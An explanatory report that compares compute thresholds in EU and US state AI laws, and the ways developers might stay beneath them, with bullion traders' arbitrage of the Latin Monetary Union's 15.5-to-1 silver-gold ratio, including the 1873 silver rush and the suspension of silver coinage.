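# Compute thresholds in AI law and the silver-gold arbitrage of the Latin Monetary Union

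## The two rules being compared

A compute threshold in an artificial intelligence (AI) law is the number of arithmetic operations above which training a model places additional legal duties on its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and three American states have set it at 10^26. Hardware and training methods change every year, but the thresholds stay the same until someone amends them.

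In 1865 four European countries agreed to coin silver and gold at a fixed ratio of 15.5 to 1 by weight, and traders profited whenever the market ratio moved far enough from it. A compute threshold is also a number fixed in law. Can AI developers exploit it in the same way? The general practice, called regulatory arbitrage, is rearranging an activity to get better legal treatment while leaving its substance much the same. The comparison is this report's own. Economic historians have written at length about the ratio, and lawyers and AI researchers about the thresholds, but no published work seems to compare the two.

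### The Latin Monetary Union

France, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland signed their monetary convention on 23 December 1865, and it came into force the following August. Greece joined soon afterwards. The British press gave the arrangement its name, the Latin Monetary Union. Its members kept their own currencies and created no common institutions, but they shared a specification for coins, so a French merchant could accept Italian lire knowing how much metal they contained. The specification came from France, where one franc meant either 4.5 grams of fine silver or about 0.2903 grams of fine gold, a ratio of 15.5 to 1. A system in which both metals are full legal money at a fixed rate is called bimetallism. The rate set by law is the legal ratio, and the rate at which dealers actually swap silver for gold is the market ratio.

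Under free coinage, anyone could bring metal to the mint and have it made into legal coin, without limit and for a small charge. Under the French rates of 1803, a kilogram of silver at the standard purity of 90 percent was worth 200 francs in coin, and a kilogram of gold at the same purity was worth 3,100. Someone with 15.5 kilograms of silver therefore received the same sum as someone with one kilogram of gold, less the charge, whatever the market prices of the metals that day, and either could pay debts with the coins. Among silver coins, this arrangement applied only to the five-franc piece. The smaller ones, from 20 centimes to 2 francs, were only 83.5 percent silver, and governments issued them on their own account in limited amounts.

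### Training compute and how to estimate it

The AI laws measure training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that can hold fractions and very large or small values. This count is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers quote. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled.

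Lawmakers picked this quantity because it roughly tracks what a model can do. As developers add compute along with data and model size, the model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Practical abilities improve too, though less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a simple arithmetic test, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is also practical to regulate, since a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it afterwards, and large amounts are so expensive that a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. The article still recommends using a threshold only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise measure of harm.

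The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the two common methods of estimating total training compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

One method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) processed during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token.

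For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Tokens count each time the model trains on them. Another model in the guidelines trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its token count D is about 10 trillion.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The Commission applies this formula to an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 processors, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. Multiplying that by a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 percent gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

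The Commission gives Nvidia's later H100 chip a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. By the same formula, 10,000 of these chips at 50 percent utilisation would take a little over three weeks to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the American states' threshold of 10^26 in the same time would require 100,000 chips.

Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model whose true total was slightly above the 10^25 threshold.

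### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

The AI Act's threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 classifies such a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 2026 amendments left this figure unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

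The provider, the company that puts the model on the European market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing time in advance, the notice can fall due before training has finished. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported. Providers that ignore them now risk fines.

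The European threshold creates only a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must prove this and meet the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as an argument, because in its view the model still poses the risk they address. It can also designate a model below the threshold. The guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must generally produce documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

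California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statute, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute.

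Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

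The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A start-up with a very large model but little revenue has only the lighter duties, so a developer could try to avoid the heavier ones by staying under either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold.

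Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, but the act is not yet in force. The current wording, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), repeats California's 10^26 test and $500 million revenue test and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill also used compute to define large developers. The amendment replaced that definition with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

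New York's duties largely follow California's, but New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and adds a form of registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew every two years. The state had opened registration by mid-November, when the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

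Illinois enacted its own law with a 10^26 threshold in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state act of this type and the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the audit requirement does not begin until 2028. In December 2026, therefore, only the European and Californian thresholds are in effect.

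President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, was the first legal instrument to use a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it on returning to office. California's legislature also passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

### A rate of exchange and a line on a scale

The monetary rule and the AI rules differ in form. The union fixed a rate of exchange between silver and gold, so a dealer could compare the mint's rate with the market's, work out the gain on each kilogram, and keep bringing metal for as long as the gap lasted. A compute threshold is a point on a single scale, the number of operations, and developers cannot exchange their operations for anything else under it.

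In California, models trained with 9 × 10^25 and 10^24 operations both fall outside the definition of a frontier model, so going further below the 10^26 threshold brings no extra legal benefit. The law gives a developer a reason to change its plans only if they would take a model over the threshold. By staying below it, the developer avoids the duties attached to that model, though perhaps not all of them, since a company with another model above 10^26 is a frontier developer anyway.

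Each compute threshold contains a kind of exchange rate. To add up operations, a law has to treat them as interchangeable. The state laws set a legal ratio of one to one between integer and floating-point operations, regardless of what either costs or contributes to the finished model. The threshold comes closest to the mint's treatment of silver and gold when a developer gets more out of each counted operation and so trains a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

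## How traders profited from the 15.5 to 1 ratio

The French mint kept to its 1803 prices of 200 francs for a kilogram of silver and 3,100 for a kilogram of gold, whatever happened in the bullion market. When the market ratio differed from 15.5 to 1, dealers could buy whichever metal was selling below the mint's price and have the mint coin it at the old rate.

### One round of the trade

Suppose the market ratio is 16.5 to 1. A dealer starts with 3,100 francs in gold coins, which weigh one kilogram, sells them in London as metal and buys 16.5 kilograms of silver of the same purity. The Paris mint makes this silver into five-franc pieces worth 16.5 × 200, or 3,300 francs. The dealer is 200 francs better off, a gross gain of about 6.5 percent.

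To repeat the trade, the dealer needed gold coins, which were easy to get. According to *Modern monetary systems*, people in France could always exchange a 20-franc gold coin for four five-franc silver pieces. In effect, the French public sold the dealer gold for 15.5 times its weight in silver, while buyers in London paid 16.5 times.

The dealer knew what the silver had cost, and the law fixed what the mint would give for it, so the trade required no forecast. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' 1879 committee report, *Convention monétaire conclue à Paris*, describes how speculators bought silver bars cheaply, hurried them to the mints and passed the coins at face value.

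A ratio of 16.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the gap was never that wide while the mints were freely open. Schüepp (1914), in *Neue Beiträge zur Schweiz. Münz- und Währungsgeschichte*, recorded that the Swiss mint paid 212 francs for a kilogram of pure silver in 1874, 208 to 209 in 1875 and an average of 195 in 1876. A kilogram of pure gold made 3,444 francs in coin, so the ratios were about 16.2, 16.5 and 17.7. By then the union had already limited silver coinage. For 1873, the last year of open mints, *Monetary Events Since 1786 Part 3* gives a London silver price of 59¼ pence an ounce, or about 15.9 to 1. At that ratio a dealer could turn 3,100 francs into 3,180, a gross gain of only 2.6 percent.

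### Costs and the band around 15.5

Traders first had to pay the mint's charge. The law of 1803 limited this charge to the cost of manufacture, which it set at 9 francs per kilogram of gold and 3 francs per kilogram of silver, according to a report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives that quotes the article. That is 0.3 percent of the value of the gold but 1.5 percent of the value of the silver, since a given sum in silver weighs 15.5 times as much as the same sum in gold.

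Silver was also expensive to move. Schüepp reports that in 1869 the Swiss government sent 1.1 million francs' worth of unwanted papal silver coins out of the country at a cost of 16,515 francs, or about 1.5 percent. Bars were probably cheaper to handle than small change, so this figure likely overstates what a bullion dealer paid for freight and insurance.

Dealers also had to wait for the mint to coin their silver. A Belgian order of 1867 fixed how much the mint could coin each day, according to the papers published with the *Loi autorisant le gouvernement à limiter ou à suspendre le monnayage d'argent* of 1873. The government told the Belgian Chamber of Representatives that the mint had struck 73.5 million francs in five-franc pieces between January and August 1873. In September the National Bank still had 12.8 million francs' worth of silver waiting to be coined, about six weeks' work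 at that pace. The dealer's money earned nothing during the wait, so the calculation below includes lost interest at an assumed 5 percent a year.

| Francs, starting from 3,100 in gold coin | Market ratio 16.5 | Market ratio 15.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of the new silver coins | 3,300 | 3,180 |
| Mint charge, 3 francs per kilogram | −50 | −48 |
| Freight and insurance, 1.5 percent | −50 | −48 |
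| Six weeks' interest at 5 percent a year | −18 | −18 |
| Gain or loss after costs | +83 | −33 |

At a market ratio of 16.5, the dealer clears about 2.7 percent, a large return for a six-week trade that anyone can repeat. At 15.9, the same costs would produce a loss. Yet large amounts of silver reached the mints in 1873 at roughly that ratio, so dealers must have been paying less. Lower mint charges partly explain this. The 1803 charges would have left a seller of gold with 3,091 francs per kilogram and a seller of silver with 197, an effective ratio of 15.69. *Modern monetary systems* puts the effective French ratio at 15.59 and later 15.58, which implies that the charges had fallen.

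Costs therefore create a band around 15.5 where the trade loses money in both directions. With the 1803 mint charges alone, bringing silver to the mint was profitable only when the market ratio rose above 15.74, and bringing gold was profitable only when it fell below 15.46. If freight, insurance and interest add another 1 percent, the band runs from 15.3 to 15.9. The later, lower mint charges reduce the upper limit to about 15.75.

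Economic historians call this the bimetallic band. *Water Seeks a Level*, which models the French system between 1850 and 1870, treats movements of the market ratio inside the band as a normal part of bimetallism, not as signs of collapse. The edges of the band also moved. *Adjusting to the Gold Rush* examines the exchange rates between Paris and London at which shipping metal became worthwhile. It finds that these rates moved closer together during large disturbances in the bullion markets and apart again as the disturbances faded.

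Price data alone cannot show how wide the band was. *Beneath the Gold Points* (Bignon, Chen and Ugolini, 2017) estimated thresholds from exchange rates and bullion prices in five European financial centres. The estimates were far below the recorded costs of shipping gold and silver, and the paper concluded that such thresholds do not measure the cost of the bullion trade.

### Gold in, silver out

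The metal that was profitable to bring to the mint changed more than once. Between 1820 and 1850 the market ratio stayed above 15.5, so traders took silver to the French mint and gold left circulation. Under King Louis Philippe (1830–1848), France coined 1,757 million francs in silver and 216 million in gold.

Gold discoveries in California and Australia then made gold cheaper, the market ratio fell to about 15.3 for a time, and the trade reversed. A dealer could now collect 3,100 francs in five-franc pieces, export the 15.5 kilograms of silver in them and buy 1.013 kilograms of gold, which the mint made into 3,140 francs. After the mint's charge of 9 francs, the dealer gained about 31 francs, or 1 percent, before freight and interest.

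Swiss records of silver purchases show the same gap. Between 1860 and 1862 the Swiss mint paid 225 to 227 francs for a kilogram of pure silver, while five-franc pieces containing that much silver had a face value of only 222 francs, so the coins were worth more as metal than as money. Schüepp notes that the mint melted five-franc pieces to make small change, buying some at 2 or 3 centimes above face value.

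Trade figures show the scale of the exchange. The American economist Laughlin, in *The History of Bimetallism in the United States*, gives France's net imports of both metals for each year from 1849. The table sets a selection of these figures beside the market ratio. The numerical ratios come from the Swiss purchase prices, except the one for 1873, which comes from the London quotation. For years without a number, the table shows only whether the annual average was above or below 15.5.

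| Year | Market ratio | Net gold imports ($ million) | Net silver imports ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | above 15.5 | 3.4 | 14.6 |
| 1853 | below 15.5 | 57.8 | −23.4 |
| 1857 | below 15.5 | 89.2 | −72.0 |
| 1860 | about 15.2 | 62.2 | −31.4 |
| 1862 | about 15.2 | 33.0 | −17.2 |
| 1866 | below 15.5 | 93.0 | 9.0 |
| 1869 | above 15.5 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| 1872 | above 15.5 | −10.6 | 20.4 |
| 1873 | about 15.9 | −21.6 | 36.2 |

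From 1852 to 1864, France took in about $680 million of gold and sent out about $345 million of silver. Under the Second Empire, from 1852 to 1870, its mints coined 6,152 million francs in gold and 625 million in silver.

Between 1865 and 1870, by contrast, both metals flowed in. Swapping one metal for the other is profitable only when the ratio is at the edges of the band. When the ratio is well inside the band, gold and silver can arrive together as foreigners settle their bills. *Water Seeks a Level* connects these two patterns to the ratio's position within the band.

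### Gresham's law

Gresham's law, named after Sir Thomas Gresham, a financial agent of Queen Elizabeth I, is the rule that "bad money drives out good." It applies when two kinds of money have the same legal value but different market values. People then pay their debts with the kind that costs less to obtain, and they melt, export or hoard the other.

In this rule, "bad" means only that the law values a metal above its market price. Gold was the bad money in France in the 1850s, although most people preferred it. Laughlin quotes the French economist Michel Chevalier, who observed that the public welcomed the new gold coins because they were easier to carry and quicker to count. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) article on the events of 1873 estimates that gold rose from less than 30 percent of French coin around 1850 to more than 85 percent in the mid-1860s. *Destabilizing the Global Monetary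 System* (Wiegand 2019) cites a similar estimate, with gold's share rising from 30 percent to more than 80 percent by the late 1860s.

France kept both gold and silver as legal standards throughout this period and never changed the ratio between them. For long stretches, though, one metal supplied most of the coins, and which metal that was changed over time.

Gresham's law can work between two coins of the same metal. In 1860, for example, Switzerland cut the silver in its smaller coins from 90 to 80 percent so that nobody would gain by melting them, while French coins of the same face value stayed at 90 percent. A kilogram of French coins therefore held enough silver for 1.125 kilograms of Swiss ones, a gross gain of 12.5 percent. According to *France and the Latin Union*, a chapter of Laughlin's book, the Swiss coins spread into France, and French coins went to Switzerland to be melted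 and recoined. In 1864 France told its public offices to refuse the Swiss coins. The following year the union adopted a common standard of 83.5 percent for small silver coins, which removed this difference.

### The silver rush of 1873

From 1867, silver was slightly cheaper on the market than at the mint's ratio, but for several years the gap hardly covered the costs of the trade. *Modern monetary systems* notes that the average market ratio sometimes fell below 15.58, the effective legal ratio after minting costs. Little silver reached the Paris mint even in 1871 and 1872, though the Franco-Prussian War and its aftermath may also have discouraged the trade.

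Laughlin reports that the French mint received 5 million francs' worth of silver in 1871 and 1872 combined, then 154 million in 1873 alone. Other accounts of the union often give the same figures. For Belgium, he reports 33 million and 111 million over the same periods. He attributes the surge to the profit that money brokers could make.

Other records broadly support Laughlin's figure of 154 million francs. A collectors' catalogue, *French Silver 5 Francs "Hercules" 1870*, lists 27.08 million five-franc pieces from the Paris mint dated 1873, or about 135 million francs, compared with 57,000 pieces dated 1872. Bordeaux struck the same type of coin, according to CoinVarieties' *France 1872-A 5 francs*, and its output could explain some of the gap. Timing could also explain some of it, because Laughlin counted the silver that people presented, and the mint may not have struck all of it by December.

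France's net silver imports in 1873 were $36.2 million, or roughly 180 million francs, enough to supply the 154 million francs the mint coined.

The smaller figure covers only five-franc pieces, which the mint would strike for the public without limit. By Schüepp's count, the French government also issued about 45.6 million francs in smaller silver coins in 1871 and 1872. So France was coining a fair amount of silver before the rush, but private sellers were bringing in very little of it.

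In Belgium the change was even larger relative to the past. The government expected the year's coinage of five-franc pieces to exceed 100 million francs, compared with 346 million in all the years from 1832 to 1872. Most of the year's coinage was for the National Bank, so private dealers trading for themselves were not the mint's only source of silver.

Arbitrage was only one reason gold left France as silver arrived. After losing the Franco-Prussian War, France also had to pay Germany an indemnity equal to more than 20 percent of a year's output, and the payments lasted until September 1873. Gold exports from 1871 to 1873 therefore cannot measure the bullion dealers' trade. The amount of silver people brought to the mints is better evidence.

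### Who gained and who lost

The dealers' profit was small compared with the sums they moved. French and Belgian mints took in 265 million francs' worth of silver in 1873. At a market ratio of 15.9, the gain on all of it would have been about 7 million francs before charges, freight and interest.

Owners of silver also gained, because the open mints still paid a price for it that the rest of the market no longer would. These owners included mining companies and, potentially, the German government, which was replacing its silver currencies with gold. Gold producers had benefited in the same way in the 1850s, when French demand, which Chevalier compared to a parachute, slowed the fall in gold's value.

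The loss from this trade built up in the country's stock of money, which came to contain more silver as silver fell in value. The mint lost nothing, because it turned the traders' silver into coins and charged them for the work. A shopkeeper who accepted a five-franc piece lost nothing either, as long as the next person accepted it for five francs. The loss would become visible only if the state had to redeem the coins in gold or sell them as metal.

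By September 1885 the market ratio had reached about 20, so a five-franc piece contained silver worth roughly 3.88 francs. For the 265 million francs' worth of silver brought to the mints in 1873, the gap between face value and market value was about 60 million francs. This was many times what the dealers could have earned, mostly because silver kept falling after they sold.

Laughlin put the union's stock of five-franc pieces in 1885 at 3,910 million francs, of which 3,100 million was in French coins. At a ratio of 20 to 1, the metal in the French coins was worth about 700 million francs less than their face value. Only a small part of this loss came from the rush of 1873, since France had coined far more silver under Louis Philippe.

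Much of the silver ended up in the vaults of the Bank of France. People within the union took the coins at face value, but foreigners wanted gold, so the bank had to pay them from a limited gold reserve. France could not easily sell its silver, because selling it would have turned a paper loss into a real one.

The trade of the 1850s turned out much better for France, which exchanged silver for gold before the price of silver fell sharply. At the time, it mainly hurt people who needed small change, because the smaller silver coins disappeared along with the five-franc pieces. Whether arbitrage hurt the country with the open mint therefore depended on what later happened to the price of the metal it had taken in.

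### Why one open mint exposed the whole union

Every member's coins had the same weight and purity, and public offices throughout the union accepted them. A dealer could therefore have silver coined in Brussels and spend it in Paris. If one government closed its mint to silver, dealers could take bullion to another member's mint and bring the coins back. The document attached to the monetary agreement of January 1874 argued that restrictions by individual members would fail as long as any member continued to issue the coins.

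While it was profitable to send silver to Belgium's mint, the mint produced more five-franc pieces than the country needed. By 1885 Belgian pieces made up 12.5 percent of the French circulation, according to Laughlin. France insisted that Belgium redeem every coin bearing its stamp if the union broke up. Belgium objected that many of these coins had never circulated in Belgium, and that it had minted coins for Switzerland, Italy and even France. The treaty of 1865 had fixed the weight and purity of the five-franc piece, but it did not limit how many each country could make or specify who would pay to redeem them.

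Belgium walked out of the 1885 conference over the question. It came back before the end of the year, after France agreed that Belgium would formally redeem only half of the Belgian coins. The other half could return through ordinary trade, and Belgium promised not to obstruct them.

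## Why the ratio lasted and how governments ended the trade

When silver fell below the mint's price, dealers bought it in London with gold from French circulation. Their purchases supported the price of silver there and made gold more plentiful abroad, which pushed the market ratio back towards 15.5. In the 1850s, when gold was the cheaper metal, the same process ran in reverse. The trade therefore helped keep the market close to the legal ratio, as long as France had enough of the metal dealers wanted to take away.

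The system absorbed a very large rise in gold production in this way. World gold production in 1864 was fourteen or fifteen times what it had been at the start of the century, while silver production had grown by only a third, according to *France and the Latin Union*. But *Modern monetary systems* records that before 1873 the London price of silver rarely implied a market ratio above 16 or below 15. The mix of coins in France changed far more than the price did, as gold replaced most of the silver. If all the silver coins had left France, dealers would have had none to take in exchange for gold, and the market ratio could have drifted away from 15.5.

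### How much France could absorb

Flandreau (1996), in *The French Crime of 1873*, argues that bimetallism might have survived the 1870s. His model of the system, which later researchers have reused, divides the world into countries that use gold, countries that use silver, and a bimetallic bloc in which France held at least 90 percent of the coin. Each group needs a stock of money in proportion to its output. The gold countries hold only gold and the silver countries only silver, so the bimetallic bloc holds whatever is left of both. Gold and silver coins circulate together in the bloc only if

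m_G < g < 1 − m_S

Here m_G is the gold countries' share of world demand for metallic money, m_S is the silver countries' share, and g is gold's share of the world's monetary metal, with gold valued at 15.5 times its weight in silver.

Flandreau estimated these two shares by comparing France's stock of coin between 1850 and 1870 with the gold and silver mined worldwide. He obtained 0.37 for m_G and 0.39 for m_S. The legal ratio could therefore hold as long as gold made up between 37 and 61 percent of the world's monetary metal. The bimetallic bloc accounted for the remaining 24 percent of demand.

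Suppose gold makes up 55 percent of the world total and silver 45 percent. The gold countries take 37 points of gold, which leaves 18 for the bloc, and the silver countries take 39 points of silver, which leaves 6. Three quarters of the bloc's money is then gold. If gold's share of the world total drops by one point, the bloc loses a point of gold and gains a point of silver, and gold's share of its money falls by about four points. A modest change in the world's metal stocks therefore caused a large change in France's.

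A country that switched from silver to gold moved the limits. If it accounted for 5 percent of world demand, the lower limit would rise from 37 to 42 percent, because the gold countries would need that much more gold. If enough countries switched, France would be left with only silver.

### Why Germany switched to gold

Most German states used silver money in the 1860s. Because the French mint tied silver to gold, these states had a nearly fixed exchange rate with gold countries such as Britain. As silver drained out of France, German economists began to fear that France would end up on gold and leave Germany with a fluctuating currency. In 1861 the Hamburg economist Adolf Soetbeer urged Germany to adopt gold first. He reasoned that each country that gave up silver would lower the price of silver, so countries that waited would lose more when they sold theirs.

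Wiegand tested whether this fear was reasonable by forecasting gold and silver production from the figures available at the time. In two of his three forecasts from the late 1860s, gold drove silver out of France within 12 to 15 years. In the third, which treated the gold discoveries around 1850 as a single event, gold still rose to well over 90 percent of French coin. The danger receded only when American silver mining expanded in the 1870s, which hardly anyone in the 1860s had predicted.

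Germany could not easily adopt gold on its own, because it needed a buyer for its old silver and only France was large enough. The banker and politician Ludwig Bamberger said the difficulty was "where to put the silver", never where to find the gold. France could deter a German reform by threatening to close its mint to silver. But it was reluctant to actually close it without provocation, because silver would then lose value and France would bear a loss on its own coins, as Wiegand (2023) points out in *Gold Silver Monetary Stability*.

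The Franco-Prussian War removed this threat. The peace treaty of May 1871 made the withdrawal of German troops conditional on payment of the war indemnity, which France could pay partly in silver coin. If France had stopped treating silver as money, it would have been less able to pay. Germany used the interval to move to gold. The Berlin mint stopped coining silver in July 1871, parliament authorised gold coins that December, and Germany formally adopted the gold standard in July 1873.

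Germany could have joined the bimetallic bloc instead, and some of its leading reformers wanted to. Wiegand explains the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which Germany and France would both have done better by cooperating but neither could trust the other to do so. If both had kept bimetallism, neither would have had silver to sell at a loss. But if Germany had become bimetallic and France had then moved to gold, silver would have poured into Germany and driven out its gold. Adopting gold as its only standard protected Germany from that outcome whatever France did.

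France paid the last of the indemnity on 5 September 1873, 18 months ahead of schedule, and limited silver coinage the next day. The German government still held most of its old silver. Rudolf Delbrück, the official in charge of the reform, told parliament later that year that the government would have acted differently if it had known six months earlier how soon France would pay.

### Whether the ratio had to fail

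Laughlin, writing in 1885, thought bimetallism at a fixed ratio could not last. In his account, France had never kept both metals for long, and trading nations would always choose gold when they could. An international conference in Paris had recommended a gold standard almost unanimously in 1867, and French commissions had studied the question until 1870. Laughlin believed France would have given up silver soon afterwards if war had not broken out.

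Flandreau rejects the idea that the gold standard grew out of the contradictions of bimetallism. He estimates that France had enough gold to buy all the silver Germany wanted to sell. He attributes the French decision partly to a wish to make the German reform more expensive. His later book, *The Glitter of Gold* (2004), describes the outcome as a "massive coordination failure" within and between countries.

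Bond prices support his view that the end of bimetallism surprised the market. Flandreau and Kim Oosterlinck compared Indian government bonds payable in silver rupees with others payable in gold sterling. If investors had expected silver to collapse, they would have paid less for the rupee bonds relative to the sterling ones, but in the early 1870s they did not. They began to lose confidence only from 1875, according to *The Limits of Bimetallism* (Meissner 2015). Their earlier confidence doesn't prove that the system was sound, because investors can be wrong.

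Meissner used Flandreau's model to calculate how many countries had to adopt gold before France would have lost all its gold, if it had kept its mint open. He put the limit at the point where the countries leaving silver had a combined demand for metallic money equal to about 31 percent of France's. Germany's demand was about 27 percent of France's. The Netherlands added about 4.5 percent and Scandinavia about 1 percent, which took the total past the limit. Meissner concluded that France could not have returned to free coinage of silver after 1875. The United States replaced its paper currency with gold in 1879, and its demand grew from 23 percent of France's that year to 56 percent in 1885.

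The result depends heavily on how much gold the world had relative to silver. In Meissner's sources, the gold stock in 1873 was worth 0.77 times as much as the silver stock, while Flandreau's estimates imply about 1.3. Meissner acknowledges that with Flandreau's figure, bimetallism would have survived until at least 1885. With the economist Stefan Oppers's figure of about 1, it would have lasted until the American switch in 1879.

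Wiegand (2022), in *Pictures of a Revolution*, objects that Meissner changed the metal stocks but kept the limits Flandreau had estimated from different stocks. For the late 1860s, this combination implies that France had almost no gold coin, but gold made up nearly 90 percent of the total. This is a strong objection because the method fails for years in which the answer is known. When Wiegand re-estimated the limits using other historical figures for the stocks, they moved roughly in line with the new figures and France stayed within them, although the model fitted the data poorly.

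Wiegand then simulated what would have happened if France had kept its mint open. He put Germany's stock of coin at 31 percent of France's, a little above the 27 percent in Meissner's text.

| Stage of the simulation | Gold's share of French coin |
|---|---|
| Before the reforms | 87 percent |
| After Germany adopts gold | 56 percent |
| After the Netherlands adopts gold | 49 percent |
| After the United States adopts gold | 37 percent |

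France could therefore have kept the ratio through the 1870s without help, but it would have gone back to using mainly silver while its largest trading partners used gold. By 1889 gold would have made up less than a quarter of its coin. Wiegand treats the 1889 estimate with caution, since a guaranteed price for silver might have led to even more mining. He also thinks doubts about the system's longer-term survival are well justified. His simulation supports Flandreau's claim that nothing forced France to act in 1873, but it also shows that keeping the mint open to silver would have become steadily less attractive.

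Wiegand explains the French decision by who would bear the loss if the price of silver fell, though he calls this explanation speculative. At the end of 1873, silver made up only 17 percent of French coin, and Germany held more monetary silver than France did, so Germany would have borne most of the loss if the price had fallen at that point. Each month the mint stayed open would have moved more of the silver, and more of the eventual loss, to France. Silvant (2013) puts more weight on the deterioration of public finances, which in her account defeated bimetallism and eased the change to another system.

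Meissner argues that the French decision also helped persuade the Netherlands, the Scandinavian countries and others to choose gold, because they wanted the same standard as their trading partners and did not want to hold silver whose price nobody would support. Their choices made it harder for France to reopen its mint. He thinks few officials in 1873 understood how much the system could absorb, or how quickly their own restrictions would reduce that capacity.

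### From limits to full suspension

The French limit of September 1873 could not stop the trade across the union, because one open mint exposed every member. On 18 December Belgium passed an act allowing its government to suspend the coinage of five-franc pieces. The members then met in Paris and agreed on 31 January 1874 to end free coinage of silver and set a quota for each country. *France and the Latin Union* lists the quotas for the first three years.

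| Quota of five-franc pieces (million francs) | 1874 | 1875 | 1876 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 60 | 75 | 54 |
| Italy | 40, plus 20 extra | 50 | 36 |
| Belgium | 12 | 15 | 10.8 |
| Switzerland | 8 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Greece | none listed | none listed | 3.6 |

The French and Belgian quotas for 1874 totaled 72 million francs, compared with the 265 million that people had brought to the two countries' mints the year before. The agreement made an exception for some silver already waiting at the mints. For 1876 Laughlin gives a total of 120 million francs, although the quotas he lists add up to 111.6 million. Switzerland coined none of its quota in 1875 or 1876.

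The members described both the quotas and the German silver sales that prompted them as temporary. A paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives calls this policy a cautious "attitude expectante", or waiting attitude, and reports a view from a British inquiry that nobody could judge the causes of silver's fall until Germany had finished selling. But Germany lost heavily on its sales and halted them in 1879, when it had sold little more than half of its silver. According to *Monetary Events Since 1786 Part 3*, silver then stood at 51¼ pence an ounce, or a gold-silver ratio of about 18.4 to 1.

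France suspended silver coinage by decree on 6 August 1876, a day after a law allowed the government to do so. According to Meissner, the Bank of France, which faced a large loss on its silver reserves, had sponsored the law. In 1877 the union coined only 10 million francs' worth of five-franc pieces, all for Italy. The treaty of 5 November 1878 then suspended their coinage throughout the union. It described the suspension as provisional, but coinage could resume only if every member agreed.

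| Date | Measure | Time since the first French limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 1873 | France limits silver coinage | |
| 18 December 1873 | Belgium authorises suspension | 3 months |
| 31 January 1874 | The union sets quotas | 5 months |
| 6 August 1876 | France suspends silver coinage | 2 years 11 months |
| 5 November 1878 | The union suspends silver coinage | 5 years 2 months |
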